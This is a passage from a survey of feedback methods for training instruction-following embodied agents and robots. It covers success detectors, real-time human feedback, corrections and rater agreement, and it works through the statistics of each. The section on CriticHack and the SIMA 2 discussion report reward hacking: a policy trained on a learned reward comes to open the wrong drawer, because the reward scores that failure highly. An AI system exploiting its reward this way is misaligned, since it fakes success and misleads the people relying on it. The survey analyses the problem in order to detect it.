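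The researchers compared the two detectors on one task, inserting the large gear, in 100 trials. The robot ran through different tasks in sequence, so other gears could already be in place. The policy trained on the purpose-built classifier's selections succeeded 33% of the time, and the one trained on Flamingo's succeeded 30% of the time. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 16 points in the classifier's favour to 10 points in Flamingo's. The reset method mattered much more than the choice of detector, since Flamingo's policy for this gear had succeeded 70% of the time after manual resets.

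The result shows that a policy can learn something from demonstrations selected by a detector, but it gives little evidence about how accurate the detector has to be. Both detectors were at least 95% accurate on this task in familiar conditions, so they probably selected nearly the same demonstrations. Du and colleagues also did not report results for a policy trained on all the demonstrations, which would have shown whether filtering helped.

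*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani et al., 2023) gave detectors a larger role. RoboCat is a robot policy that takes its goals as images of the finished task, not as sentences, but its training also required verdicts. Crowd workers watched demonstrations and attempts by earlier policies, and marked the time step after which each task was solved, if there was one. The team used classifiers trained on these marks while robots practised without supervision.

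The software used the classifiers' output to label the new recordings. Any attempt can serve as an example of reaching its own final image, whether or not it succeeded at the intended task. A successful attempt can also serve as an example for the final image of another success at the same task, so the policy learns to complete the task rather than reproduce one exact arrangement of objects. This second use required the classifiers to identify the successful attempts. The software also used the classifiers to select what to run next. Once a gear was in place, for example, the robot could practise removing it, so nobody had to reset the scene.

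Neither use requires every verdict to be right. A failure wrongly judged a success adds one misleading recording to a large collection, or starts the wrong policy for one episode. For the final success rates, Bousmalis and colleagues had people count the successes because human counts were more accurate.

### Why a good filter may be a bad reward

None of these three studies trained an agent by reinforcement learning on its detector's verdicts. The Playroom team left that to future work. Du and colleagues wrote that running a large model during training took a lot of computation, and that the effects of false positives and false negatives needed more study first. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) also describes fine-tuned success detectors as coming first and their use in reinforcement learning as coming later. Detectors have since been used this way on physical robots, as in *RoboReward*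 (2026).

Filtering uses the detector only on existing recordings, but in reinforcement learning the agent can learn to produce more of any failure that the detector labels as a success.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. When the reward was the success probability from *Robometer*, training raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 points, from 17.2%, but also raised the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's record of success, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6.

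The usual accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. Among the robot's attempts before training, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. When the failure was an attempt that opened the wrong drawer, the success scored higher only 54% of the time, close to chance.

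An outcome can become more common even if it scores lower than success. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result for reinforcement learning that penalises departures from the initial policy. At the optimum,

new share of an attempt ∝ old share × e^(score / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed and score 0.8, 14% open the wrong drawer and score 0.7, and the remaining 69% achieve little and score 0.2. With β = 0.5, successes rise to 35% and wrong-drawer attempts to 23%, while the rest fall to 42%. Both high-scoring outcomes grow at the expense of the low-scoring one.

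This suggests that the household results lack a breakdown of failures by type. Balanced accuracy weights all failures equally, so a detector that scores 85% could recognise every idle agent as a failure but accept many agents that lift the wrong toy. To check for this, raters would have to record how each attempt failed. Luo and colleagues use such a breakdown to predict, before any training, which failures a reward will encourage. They sort the untrained policy's attempts by outcome and compare the average scores. The predictions held in all nine studies where they tried this. In simulation a program can sort the attempts, but a person would have to do it for requests that no program can check.

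## Feedback given while the agent is in use

Most judgements in the earlier studies came from raters who watched recordings. A person working with an agent is already watching it and knows what they meant by their request, so they can judge the agent as it acts.

### Button presses in a card game

In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) trained an agent this way in CerealBar, a game in which a leader and a follower collect sets of three cards that differ in colour, shape and number. A person always played the leader, who acts as the setter and types instructions. The agent played the follower, who can step forward or back, turn left or right, or stop to end the instruction.

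The leader could press a positive or negative button at any moment while the agent moved. A "reboot" button stopped the agent, counted as a negative press and cleared any waiting instructions.

A press doesn't identify the action it concerns, and people take time to react. Suhr and Artzi therefore shifted each press back by d = 0.2 seconds and matched it to the action under way at the earlier time:

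rᵢ = sgn Σ { fⱼ : wᵢ < vⱼ − d ≤ wᵢ₊₁ },

where fⱼ is +1 or −1, vⱼ is the time of the press, and wᵢ is the time when the leader's screen began to show action i. Suppose the agent starts turning left at 10.0 seconds and stepping forward at 11.0. A negative press at 11.1 seconds counts as 10.9, so the turn gets the −1. If the presses for an action cancel out, that action gets no reward.

This rule gave a reward to 63.1% of actions. Leaders may wait several steps to see where the agent is heading, so the software also gave each unlabelled action the reward of the next labelled one, if one followed within eight actions. It did not pass back negative rewards for stopping. Passing rewards back raised the share of actions with a reward to 82.2%. In a manual check of 100 instructions, about 7% of the rewards were wrong, and passing rewards back did not increase that share.

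The rules of the game helped remove bad labels. For instance, the software discarded an example if the leader pressed the positive button for an action that produced an invalid set of cards. A household robot would have no such rules for detecting a mistaken press.

### The learning rule

Suhr and Artzi treated learning as a contextual bandit problem, in which training maximises the immediate reward for each action and ignores later consequences. Each rewarded action contributes the gradient

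Δ = c × r × ∇ ln π(a | x, o), with c = min(1, π(a | x, o) / π_old(a | x, o)),

where x is the instruction, o is the observation, π is the current policy's probability for action a, and π_old is the probability under the policy that took the action. A reward of +1 makes the action more probable and −1 makes it less probable. The factor c weakens the push against actions that the agent has mostly abandoned. If an action's probability has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, c is 0.25. Without this factor, the gradient could grow without limit as the probability approached zero.

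For human demonstrations, r and c are both 1, so the rule becomes behavioural cloning. The researchers could therefore mix feedback with their initial data, which consisted of 8,790 instructions from games between two people.

The method has no reward model, so the agent, unlike the robot in *CriticHack*, has no learned score to exploit. However, each press gives information only about actions the agent took while someone was watching.

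### Eleven rounds of play

In each round, people played with the current agent, and the researchers then trained a new one from scratch on all the data collected so far. Eleven rounds produced 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions. To measure accuracy, crowd workers judged recordings of 800 completed instructions per round, and the researchers counted every rebooted instruction as a failure. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1% and began to level off after the sixth round.

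Players also learned how to work with the agent, which could explain some of the gain. To check this, Suhr and Artzi deployed the first and last agents side by side without telling players which one they had. The first agent now scored 70.4%, almost 4 points more than it had originally, and the last scored 83.6%. Roughly 20% of the total improvement therefore came from the players, and the remaining 13 points came from the agent.

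The players' requests changed too. Instructions that named several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7%, and references to landmarks such as trees and ponds fell from 17.9% to 13.5%. Suhr and Artzi suggest that players avoided multi-card requests because they were harder and riskier. At about 14 instructions per game, the agent would have received only one multi-card request every two games by the end. An agent that learns from use can therefore get less practice at what it does badly. Similarly, setters in the Playhouse gave easier instructions to weaker agents.

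Ordinary users would probably give less feedback than these workers did. Workers could join and stay in an expert group, which earned 50% higher bonuses, only if they gave feedback on more than 75% of instructions.

### Feedback compared with demonstrations

In a second experiment, Suhr and Artzi ran several versions of the system at the same time for up to five rounds, with 200 games per version in each round. One version learned only from demonstrations. After each round, it received as many new games between two people as the other versions had played with users. Over the three rounds for which there were enough demonstrations, its accuracy was similar to that of the version trained on feedback. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of data were roughly equivalent as a learning signal. Collecting feedback takes one person per game instead of two.

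Even with feedback, the agent relied on demonstrations, since both versions had started from the same 8,790 demonstrated instructions. Another version, which started with about a quarter of them, improved from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, still below the 70.6% at which the other two had begun. Players rated only 2% of their first-round games with this version positively, and outside a paid study, many of them would probably have left before it improved.

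Negative presses were also useful. In the fourth round, a version that discarded them reached 76.8%, compared with 81.0% for the full system. Passing rewards back to earlier actions mattered less. A version that didn't do this was about two points behind in the third round but soon caught up.

### Taking over from the agent

A negative press shows that the agent did something wrong, but not what it should have done. For some of the recordings in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind added a second person, the co-pilot, who could demonstrate the right behaviour. The co-pilot watched from the solver's viewpoint while the setter gave the agent requests as usual. When the agent obviously failed, the co-pilot took control of its avatar, completed the task and handed control back.

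During a takeover, the software blocked the agent's own movements and speech. It also fed the co-pilot's actions to the agent as if they were its own, which kept the agent's memory consistent with events. The recording marks who was in control at each moment.

These markers show roughly when an attempt went wrong, without anyone having to label the recording. The team used them to find candidate scenarios for the Standardised Test Suite. The actions that follow a marker provide examples of recovery, which recordings of two people lack.

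A takeover does not show why the agent failed. Suppose the setter asks for the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, and the co-pilot takes over when the agent carries the duck into the pantry. The agent may have misunderstood "bedroom" or mistaken one room for another. It may even have been taking a detour that would have worked, but the takeover ended the attempt. The mistake may also have come well before the co-pilot noticed it. An episode without a takeover isn't necessarily a success, because co-pilots stepped in only for prominent failures.

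The raters' later progress marks add some of the missing detail, but the team did not test how much the takeovers contributed to the final agent.

### Success labels and corrections for robots

By late 2025, researchers were combining corrections with human success labels to train physical robots. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence for training a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a command in words and outputs robot movements. The robot attempts a task, such as folding laundry or making espresso, and a person labels the whole attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an expert operator also takes over to correct mistakes.

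RECAP estimates which moves within an attempt were good with a second network, the value function, which learns from many labelled attempts to predict how many time steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as very long ones. The advantage of a stretch of actions is

(steps expected before) − (steps taken + steps expected after).

If the robot is predicted to need 100 more steps, and after 50 steps it is predicted to need 30 more, the advantage is 100 − (50 + 30) = 20, so those actions saved 20 steps. If it drops the shirt during those 50 steps and is then predicted to need 90 more, the advantage is −40. During training, each action comes with a text label, "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. The model learns from actions with either label, and in use it receives the "positive" label so that it produces actions with higher advantage.

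Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues justified this by assuming that experts correct well. But they also wrote that taking over is disruptive, varies in quality, and can't improve subtle aspects of behavior such as speed. They used corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not have found by itself.

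Success labels alone were enough for some tasks. The team tested this on two folding tasks, without corrections in either. For T-shirts and shorts, they collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. The other task was to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, which the starting policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

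Each round of the box assembly task used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 attempts with corrections. Output per hour fell after the first round, then reached twice its starting level after the second. The team did not run this task without corrections, so it is unclear how much the corrections contributed.

### Disagreement over corrections

Later studies disagree about how far to trust the person who takes over. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, still treats every correction as positive, as RECAP does. *ROVE* (2026) argues against treating corrections as expert examples. Humanoid robots are hard to control by hand, so corrections can be hesitant, inefficient or wrong, and a robot that copies them learns the same faults. *ROVE* instead trains a value function on data of mixed quality to find the actions worth learning.

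*BEE* (2026) weights some parts of a correction more heavily than others. A network predicts how a person would correct a proposed movement and how much corrections vary along each dimension. Training then keeps the robot close to the predicted correction where the predicted variation is small and gives it more freedom elsewhere. For example, if operators always lower the gripper to the same height but approach from different sides, training constrains the height strictly but leaves the robot freer to choose the side. Consistency across many corrections suggests which part of the movement mattered, providing some of the information that a single takeover doesn't show.

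In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), operators stop giving corrections once the robot is fairly competent. After that, they only label each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and searches the successful attempts for similar moments. The robot then trains more often on what it did in those similar moments.

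Across five tasks, average success was 36.3% after training on demonstrations and 81.0% after further training on corrections. The new method raised it to 97.3%. The search for similar moments was essential. On a phone-packaging task with 16 robots, success rose from 79.2% to 86.7% with the search, but fell to 64.2% when training used all successes equally, so success labels can reduce performance if the system uses them poorly.

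The study also compared fleets of different sizes, with a fixed collection time per robot. As fleets grew, results from training on corrections stopped improving on two tasks and got worse on a third, possibly because people could not monitor so many robots. Training on success labels made the policy worse on two tasks with eight robots, but results generally kept improving as fleets grew, reaching 98.3% on phone packaging with 96 robots. This training started from a policy trained on corrections, so the result does not show that success labels could have replaced corrections from the beginning.

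*Learning from Fleet Experience* also reports an average lead of 11.5 points over RECAP. That comparison used one round of RECAP, although Amin and colleagues needed two rounds before hourly output on box assembly rose.

### Open requests and fixed tasks

All of the systems in the table below take instructions in words, but the range of goals they practised differs greatly.

| System | Goals during learning | Human signal |
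|---|---|---|
| Suhr and Artzi | Whatever players typed, within one card game | Button presses |
| DeepMind's co-pilot recordings | Varied requests in a simulated house | Takeovers, later progress marks |
| Amin and colleagues | One task at a time, after general pretraining | Success labels, corrections |
| Wang and colleagues | Eight tasks with one shared policy | Optional corrections alongside a success reward |
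| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Five fixed tasks, each trained separately | Success labels |

Of the robot systems in the table, the one in *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to open language goals. Its 16 robots shared one policy, which used the instruction to distinguish tasks such as making tea and restocking groceries. The policy averaged a success rate of 95%, but the researchers chose the eight tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the method would work on requests that users make up.

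Each human label is more useful when the task is fixed. With hundreds of labels for attempts at folding a shirt, the value function can compare the attempts directly. If every user asks for something different, each request may get only one label, and the system has to generalise from other requests. Suhr and Artzi's agent was able to do this in a small world with five actions.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot model trained to follow open-ended instructions in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms. Its training data include failed attempts, which people scored for quality from 1 to 5, marking the segments that contained mistakes. When the robot is in use, the prompt asks for high quality and no mistakes. Because people annotated recorded data, these labels do not show that the model can learn from its users' verdicts.

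A user can, however, coach the model aloud through a new task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The team then trains a second policy on the recorded coaching to give the robot the same kind of step-by-step instructions, so the robot can do the task alone. Unlike a button press, coaching tells the robot what to do next, but the user has to stay and direct it through the task.

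## How far human judges agree

People who press a button to rate an agent while using it are judging whether it did what they asked. Most labels in the earlier studies came from raters who watched a recording and had to decide what would count as success from the words of the person who set the task. Two such raters can disagree about the same recording. If they often do, a reward model learns from many wrong labels, and people can't reliably tell which of two similar agents is better.

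### The Standardised Test Suite

Much of the evidence on rater accuracy comes from the Standardised Test Suite, which DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team built in 2022 because scores from live sessions were hard to compare. In a live session the setter decides what to ask, so two agents never face the same requests. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that scores varied between participants and between sessions with the same participant. Setters also tended to give weaker agents easier instructions, which biased the scores.

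Suppose a weak agent succeeds at 70% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones, while a strong agent succeeds at 90% and 60%. If half of each agent's requests are easy, they score 45% and 75%. If setters make 70% of the weak agent's requests easy but only 40% of the strong agent's, the scores are 55% and 72%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 17. The same bias affects live scores over time, because setters ask for harder things as a team improves its agent, so the score understates the improvement.

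The suite uses a fixed set of requests. The team chose ten scenarios, some of them easy, in each of 16 categories. The scenarios came from a month of two-person Playhouse recordings that were not used for training. In each one, the agent takes over partway through the recorded episode while the setter stands still, and raters judge the result later. The software runs each scenario ten times, which gives 1,600 recordings per agent. The agent's score is the share of these that raters mark as successes.

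The rank correlation of 0.81 between these scores and those from live sessions is only an estimate. The significance levels that the team reported for other measures imply that it compared about 20 agents, in which case the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.92. A perfect match would not be desirable anyway, because the live scores also have faults. For example, many of the agents ran at about half of real-time speed, which puts them at a disadvantage with a waiting person but not in a recording. In the suite, however, the setter stands still and so can't answer a question or take an object from the agent's hand.

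### What the accuracy figures measure

The team checked its raters by mixing reference episodes with known labels into their work. The raters' balanced accuracy on these episodes was close to 90%, similar to the 90.24% in the 2020 Playroom study. For the Playhouse, Du and colleagues put human balanced accuracy at about 88% and attributed the shortfall to disagreement between raters. All of these figures measure agreement with labels that other people chose, so a rater who departs from a label may be mistaken or may have a defensible view of an unclear case.

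Raters must accept nearly every clear success, because expert players scored close to 100% on the suite. If raters rejected 12% of all successes at random, even a perfect player would score only 88%. Most of the raters' errors must therefore concern doubtful successes or failures.

Much less is known about how far raters agree on progress marks. The episodes in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* had 1.2 raters on average, so at most about a fifth of them had more than one. The paper shows one episode with marks from six raters, but most of the five million marks can't be compared with a second rater's. A reward model trained on so many marks can average out individual mistakes because it learns from many similar events, but the marks alone are not enough to determine how common those mistakes were.

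Single raters are still common in 2026. Nie and colleagues had ten people annotate 8,146 robot recordings from RoboArena, a collection of policy evaluations, with one person assigned to each recording. The team added a review and an audit by people who could not see the original annotations.

### Mistakes, ambiguous requests and strict raters

DeepMind's team also reviewed a random sample of 100 attempts by human players that raters had marked as failures:

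| Reason for the "failure" | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Player made no attempt | 25 |
| Player was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| Player ran out of time | 13 |
| Player could not control the avatar | 2 |
| Rater marked a success as a failure | 11 |
| Rater was strict about what counted as complete | 15 |
| Case was ambiguous | 15 |

The last three rows account for 41 of the 100 failures. The average player scored about 73% on the suite, so these rows correspond to about 11 percentage points of that player's apparent failure rate of 27%. The review covered only episodes marked as failures, so it doesn't measure how often raters accepted failed attempts.

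Raters sometimes make plain mistakes, such as misreading an instruction or clicking the wrong marker. A second rater is unlikely to make the same mistake on the same recording, so a majority vote removes most of these mistakes.

A vote is much less useful when the request is ambiguous. If a setter asks for a cup "near" them and the agent leaves it two metres away, a second rater sees the same sentence and video as the first and knows no more about what the setter meant. Raters of the suite disagreed about whether an object was pink or off-white, and about how many objects a room contained when one was not in plain sight. Raters may split evenly on such cases, or all choose a reading the setter did not intend. The setter can explain what they meant in a few words, but is usually absent when the rater watches the recording.

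Raters can also apply different standards to a request they understand in the same way. Some rejected a row of objects because a potted plant was lying on its side, and others rejected an attempt because the solver had typed an unnecessary message. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026), which tests networks that generate video, traces disagreements between judges to similar causes. Its judges had to decide how flat a "fully deflated" mattress must be, and whether a small glitch elsewhere in the video should fail it.

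More raters help establish which standard most people use, but a majority vote then applies that standard to everyone, including a user who wants the plant upright. A written rule can resolve the disagreement with fewer raters, but its author has to choose the standard, as the programmer of the Playroom's one-metre rule did.

### When successes are rare

Raters with 88% accuracy can still produce many false success labels when most attempts fail. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and a rater is right 88% of the time about both successes and failures. On average, the rater labels 17.6 of the successes and 9.6 of the failures as successes, so only 65% of the success labels (17.6 of 27.2) are correct. About 97% of the failure labels are correct, because failures are so common.

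Now suppose three raters judge every attempt and make their errors independently. The majority is right when at least two of them are:

0.88³ + 3 × 0.88² × 0.12 = 0.96.

The majority accepts 19.2 of the 20 successes and 3.2 of the 80 failures, so 86% of the success labels are true.

Since the failure labels are mostly right already, the two extra raters could check only the attempts that the first rater accepted. This takes about 54 extra verdicts instead of 200. If attempts keep their success label only when at least one of the extra raters agrees, 89% of the success labels are correct. The drawback is that successes the first rater rejected stay labeled as failures.

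These gains depend on independent errors, and ambiguity breaks that assumption. Consider the extreme case in which raters never make a plain mistake, but 24% of attempts are so ambiguous that each rater in effect tosses a coin. Each rater is still right 88% of the time if we take the setter's own view as the truth. But a majority of three coin tosses is no better than one toss, so the vote achieves nothing:

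| Source of the 12% error | True success labels, one rater | True success labels, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 65% | 86% |
| Half mistakes, half ambiguous attempts | 65% | 76% |
| Ambiguous attempts only | 65% | 65% |

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* offers evidence that errors cluster in this way. The videos on which an automatic judge disagreed with people were often ones on which people disagreed with each other. If all raters share a misreading, they do worse than a coin toss, because their wrong verdict is unanimous.

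Extra raters can still identify many of the ambiguous attempts. In the last row of the table, three raters would split on three quarters of these attempts. If the researchers discarded every attempt without a unanimous verdict, 87% of the remaining success labels would be true. But they would lose 18 of the 100 attempts, and a success detector needs borderline attempts to learn where success begins.

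The calculation also assumes that raters recognise successes and failures equally well, which balanced accuracy doesn't establish. A rater who is right about 96% of successes and 80% of failures has a balanced accuracy of 88%, but only 55% of their success labels are correct. If the two rates were reversed, 83% would be correct. The rate at which raters mark failures as successes is therefore more informative for training an agent than balanced accuracy.

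### Agreement on robot recordings since 2025

Recent studies mostly report how often two raters give the same label. Part of that agreement is due to chance, so many also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two raters each accept half the attempts and agree on 95% of them, κ is 0.90. If each accepts 95% of the attempts, chance alone gives an agreement of 90.5%, and the same 95% gives a κ of only 0.47. *VABench* (2026), a test of embodied spatial skills, warns for this reason that kappa understates agreement when most labels are the same.

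In several 2026 studies, two people labelled the same recordings. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used simulated household tasks, such as closing a fridge. In *RoboLineage* (2026), two experts labelled robot attempts by outcome and by the phase in which they failed. *PACER* (2026) studied robots that remove parts from computers. *RoboGaze* (2026) used videos from robot world models, which are networks that predict what a robot's cameras will record.

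| Study | Judgement | Recordings | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Success or failure | 1,000 | 95.4% |
| *RoboLineage* | Success or failure | 500 | 97.0% |
| *RoboLineage* | Main phase of failure | 500 | 91.0% |
| *PACER* | "Success" | 100 | 100% |
| *PACER* | "Near" | 100 | 93% |
| *PACER* | "Wrong location" | 100 | 98% |
| *RoboGaze* | Whether the clip contains a failure | 914 | κ = 0.74 |

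The success verdicts in this table are more consistent than the Playhouse figures suggest. Two raters who were each right 88% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on only 79% of recordings. To agree on 95.4%, each would have to be right about 98% of the time. This doesn't show that raters have become more careful, because Playhouse raters had to interpret whatever a setter had typed. Lyu and colleagues' annotators applied a fixed rubric to 65 types of short action, and the *RoboLineage* experts used success criteria that the researchers had written in advance for each task.

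Agreement falls when the question is more detailed or the recording is longer. In *RoboGaze*, κ for whether a clip contained a failure was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for clips longer than 80 seconds. Raters agreed less about when a failure happened. When two raters marked the same event, the time they both marked averaged 61% of the time marked by either rater. DeepMind's raters placed progress marks throughout five-minute episodes, so their marks were probably less consistent than their verdicts, though the generated videos in *RoboGaze* may be harder to judge than episodes in the Playhouse.

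Written definitions may also help with questions of quality. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers used written criteria for each task to grade 908 successful attempts as high, medium or low quality. For example, a high grade for picking up an object required the robot to do so without hesitating or dropping it. The engineers' agreement, measured by κ, was 0.85. In *RoboGaze*, agreement on the severity of failures was only 0.58 on a related statistic, α. The recordings in the two studies differ too much for a firm comparison.

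The choice of question can also make labels more uniform. *Grana* (2026) had 12 annotators label the progress of robots in 100 recordings. Under the study's protocol, 76% of annotations were acceptable when annotators entered progress as numbers, compared with 96% when they marked completed subtasks. This suggests that people find "the lid is on" easier to judge than "the task is 60% done", although the percentages measure acceptability rather than agreement. *RoboReward* uses five levels of completion instead of a continuous score, partly because people can apply them more consistently. An attempt that misses one minor requirement gets a 4, so a rater who objects to the sideways plant can record the flaw without calling the attempt a failure.

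Some ways of calculating agreement make it look higher. *R^3* (2026), a paper on training robots to reason in words, had three people score 100 answers from a model. Each person matched the majority on 94.7 answers on average, but their own score counted toward that majority. If two people agreed whenever the three were not unanimous, the three split on about 16 answers, and two of them would agree on about 89 on average.

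Averages over many raters need similar care. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BOT-Scale*, had eight people rate the quality of 800 robot videos and report a reliability of 0.951 for the average of all eight. If errors are independent, the reliability of an average over k raters is

rₖ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁),

where r₁ is the reliability of one rater. Solving for r₁ gives about 0.71, and three raters would reach about 0.88. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few additional raters.

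Adding raters and taking a majority vote doesn't help if the recording lacks the evidence they need. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), 17 people watched 20 silent clips of someone talking with a robot and tried to tell from the person's face and body whether the robot had made a mistake. Their agreement was no better than chance (multi-rater κ = −0.012). On average, half of them correctly identified a clip that contained a mistake.

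Lyu and colleagues also compared human verdicts with the simulator's success checks. Over 6,500 attempts, the two agreed only 69.09% of the time. One check passed an attempt that left a mug on its side under a coffee dispenser, because the mug was close enough and the gripper had moved away. Another passed an attempt in which the robot was told to lower the heat under a kettle but raised it, because the knob was still within the low range. A simulated partner built on such checks would be perfectly consistent, but it would agree with a person much less often than a second person would.

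### Adjusting for individual raters

Instead of counting every rater's label equally, researchers can estimate how each rater judges. Many of the methods come from work on language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that add a reliability parameter, β, for each annotator. In the Bradley-Terry model this gives

P(A over B) = σ(β(U(A) − U(B))).

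If A's utility is 1 higher than B's, an annotator with β = 2 prefers A 88% of the time, one with β = 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time, and one with β = 0 chooses at random. Training can then give more weight to choices by annotators with a high β.

Researchers have to estimate raters' reliabilities without knowing the right answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the reliabilities and the answers together. A procedure of this kind starts with a guess at the answers, scores each rater against them, recalculates the answers with more weight on the better raters, and repeats. Suppose one rater is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time. If the first says "success" and the other two say "failure", the probability of success is still about 78%, assuming both answers were equally likely beforehand.

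The method assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference, although the paper says this need not be a single objectively correct answer. This assumption fits disagreements caused by rater mistakes. But when raters have different standards for completion, the method can treat a consistent but unusually strict rater as unreliable, even though that rater's verdicts may be what a strict user wants.

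*PEBS* (2026) corrects for differences in how raters use a 0 to 100 scale. If one rater gives 60 to work that another would give 80, a model trained on the pooled scores learns an average that may not match any actual rater. *PEBS* estimates a correction for each rater and uses shrinkage to pull uncertain estimates towards the group average. A rater whose first five scores are low may have seen five bad attempts, so the correction is small. After 500 low scores, strictness is a more likely explanation, so the correction is larger.

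To apply these methods to embodied agents, researchers need a way to compare raters. In a collection with 1.2 raters per episode on average, few episodes allow a direct comparison. If the software assigns episodes at random, a rater who accepts far fewer than the others is probably stricter, but their acceptance rate doesn't show which rejections were wrong. If every rater also judges the same reference episodes, like those in the Standardised Test Suite, researchers can estimate separately how often each one rejects successes and accepts failures, even if only one person labels each of the remaining episodes.

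## Pretrained models in place of human judges

Researchers can test a model on reference episodes with known labels, just as they test human raters. These tests have mattered more since 2022, when pretrained models began to take over work from crowd workers, setters and raters. The first of these models wrote descriptions and instructions. By 2026, researchers were training robots on a model's judgement of each attempt.

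### Models that describe and instruct

DIAL, which Xiao and colleagues (2022) presented in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, used a small set of human descriptions to label a much larger collection of robot demonstrations. Crowd workers had described only 3.5% of the 80,000 demonstrations, or about 2,800. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained network that scores how well a sentence matches an image, on the described demonstrations. They then used it to score candidate sentences for the others, and added the best matches as new instructions for behavioural cloning. They tested the resulting policies on 60 instructions absent from the original dataset, and reported that the policies had acquired new abilities.

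CLIP can only rank the candidates it is given, so the top-ranked candidate may still describe the recording incorrectly. As with errors in the crowd workers' descriptions, these errors do less harm in behavioural cloning than they would in a reward model.

Sumers and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, had a vision-language model describe what an agent had done in DeepMind's simulated household, then used the description as the instruction in later training. By changing the prompt, they could have the model name the object that the agent had handled, such as a plane, or give its colour. With a few examples in the prompt, they could also have it sort objects into food and toys, or by an arbitrary set of preferences. A person still defined each distinction, but with a handful of examples instead of thousands of labels.

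DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team had meanwhile tried to overcome the limits of setter replay by replacing the recorded setter with a model. In 2022 the team trained a setter by behavioural cloning on people's instructions and questions, froze it, and had new agents practise on the requests it generated. A learned setter is useful only if its requests make sense, are possible in the current house, and vary enough.

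When people played with the agents live, those trained with the learned setter did as well as those trained with setter replay, but they did significantly worse on the 162 difficult scenarios from the Standardised Test Suite. The team suspected that the harder requests explained the gap, and when it tested both kinds of agent on an earlier, easier set of scenarios, they again did equally well. A setter that imitates people will mostly make common requests, which may be why its agents were unprepared for unusual ones.

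DeepMind's SIMA project has since used models both to set tasks and to judge attempts at them. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) relied on people for much of the judging. Where a game gave no usable signal of success, several judges who knew the game watched each recording. The researchers told them to be strict and to fail an attempt if the agent first did something irrelevant, even if it then completed the task.

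*SIMA 2* (2025) adds a training loop that needs no new human demonstrations. Gemini, Google's family of multimodal models, proposes a task in an unfamiliar game. The agent attempts the task, and a Gemini-based reward model scores the attempt. The scored attempts become training data for the next version of the agent, which learned new skills this way. The loop has the same weakness as the learned setter, since the agent gets no practice at tasks that Gemini never proposes. If the reward model consistently gives high scores to some kind of failure, the agent can learn to fail that way, and more scores from the same model won't reveal the problem. Researchers need human verdicts or the game's record of events to find it.

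### Failures made from successful recordings

In January 2026, *RoboReward* introduced two reward models for robots, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. To decide what the models should output, the team first trained three models on simulated tasks, using labels from the simulator. One gave verdicts, one gave continuous progress scores and one gave progress scores from 1 to 5. Policies trained on the verdicts did significantly worse than the others. Both kinds of progress score worked nearly as well as the simulator's own record of success, so the team chose the five levels, which are easier for people to apply. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the command changed, and 5 means the final state meets every requirement.

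Most public robot recordings are successful demonstrations, so the team had to create examples of the lower scores. It produced many of them by keeping a recording and changing the command:

1. GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model from OpenAI, receives one frame per second of a successful recording and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. The same model plans four other commands that the recording would satisfy to different degrees, from not at all (1) to nearly (4).
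3. Qwen3, a smaller language model, writes one command for each score.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the commands and scores against the recording. If they are inconsistent, the software generates a new set.

Suppose a recording shows the robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove. It counts as partial progress if the command is to put the pepper on the shelf, because the robot did move the pepper, but as no success if the command is to clean the pot.

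The team also cut successful recordings short and kept the original commands, so the clips show unfinished tasks, much like the early clips that Du and colleagues used for SuccessVQA. Both kinds of clip are more precise examples of failure than LOReL's mismatched sentences. But the robot in them is still competent, so neither method produces examples of mistakes such as a slipped grasp or a spilled cup.

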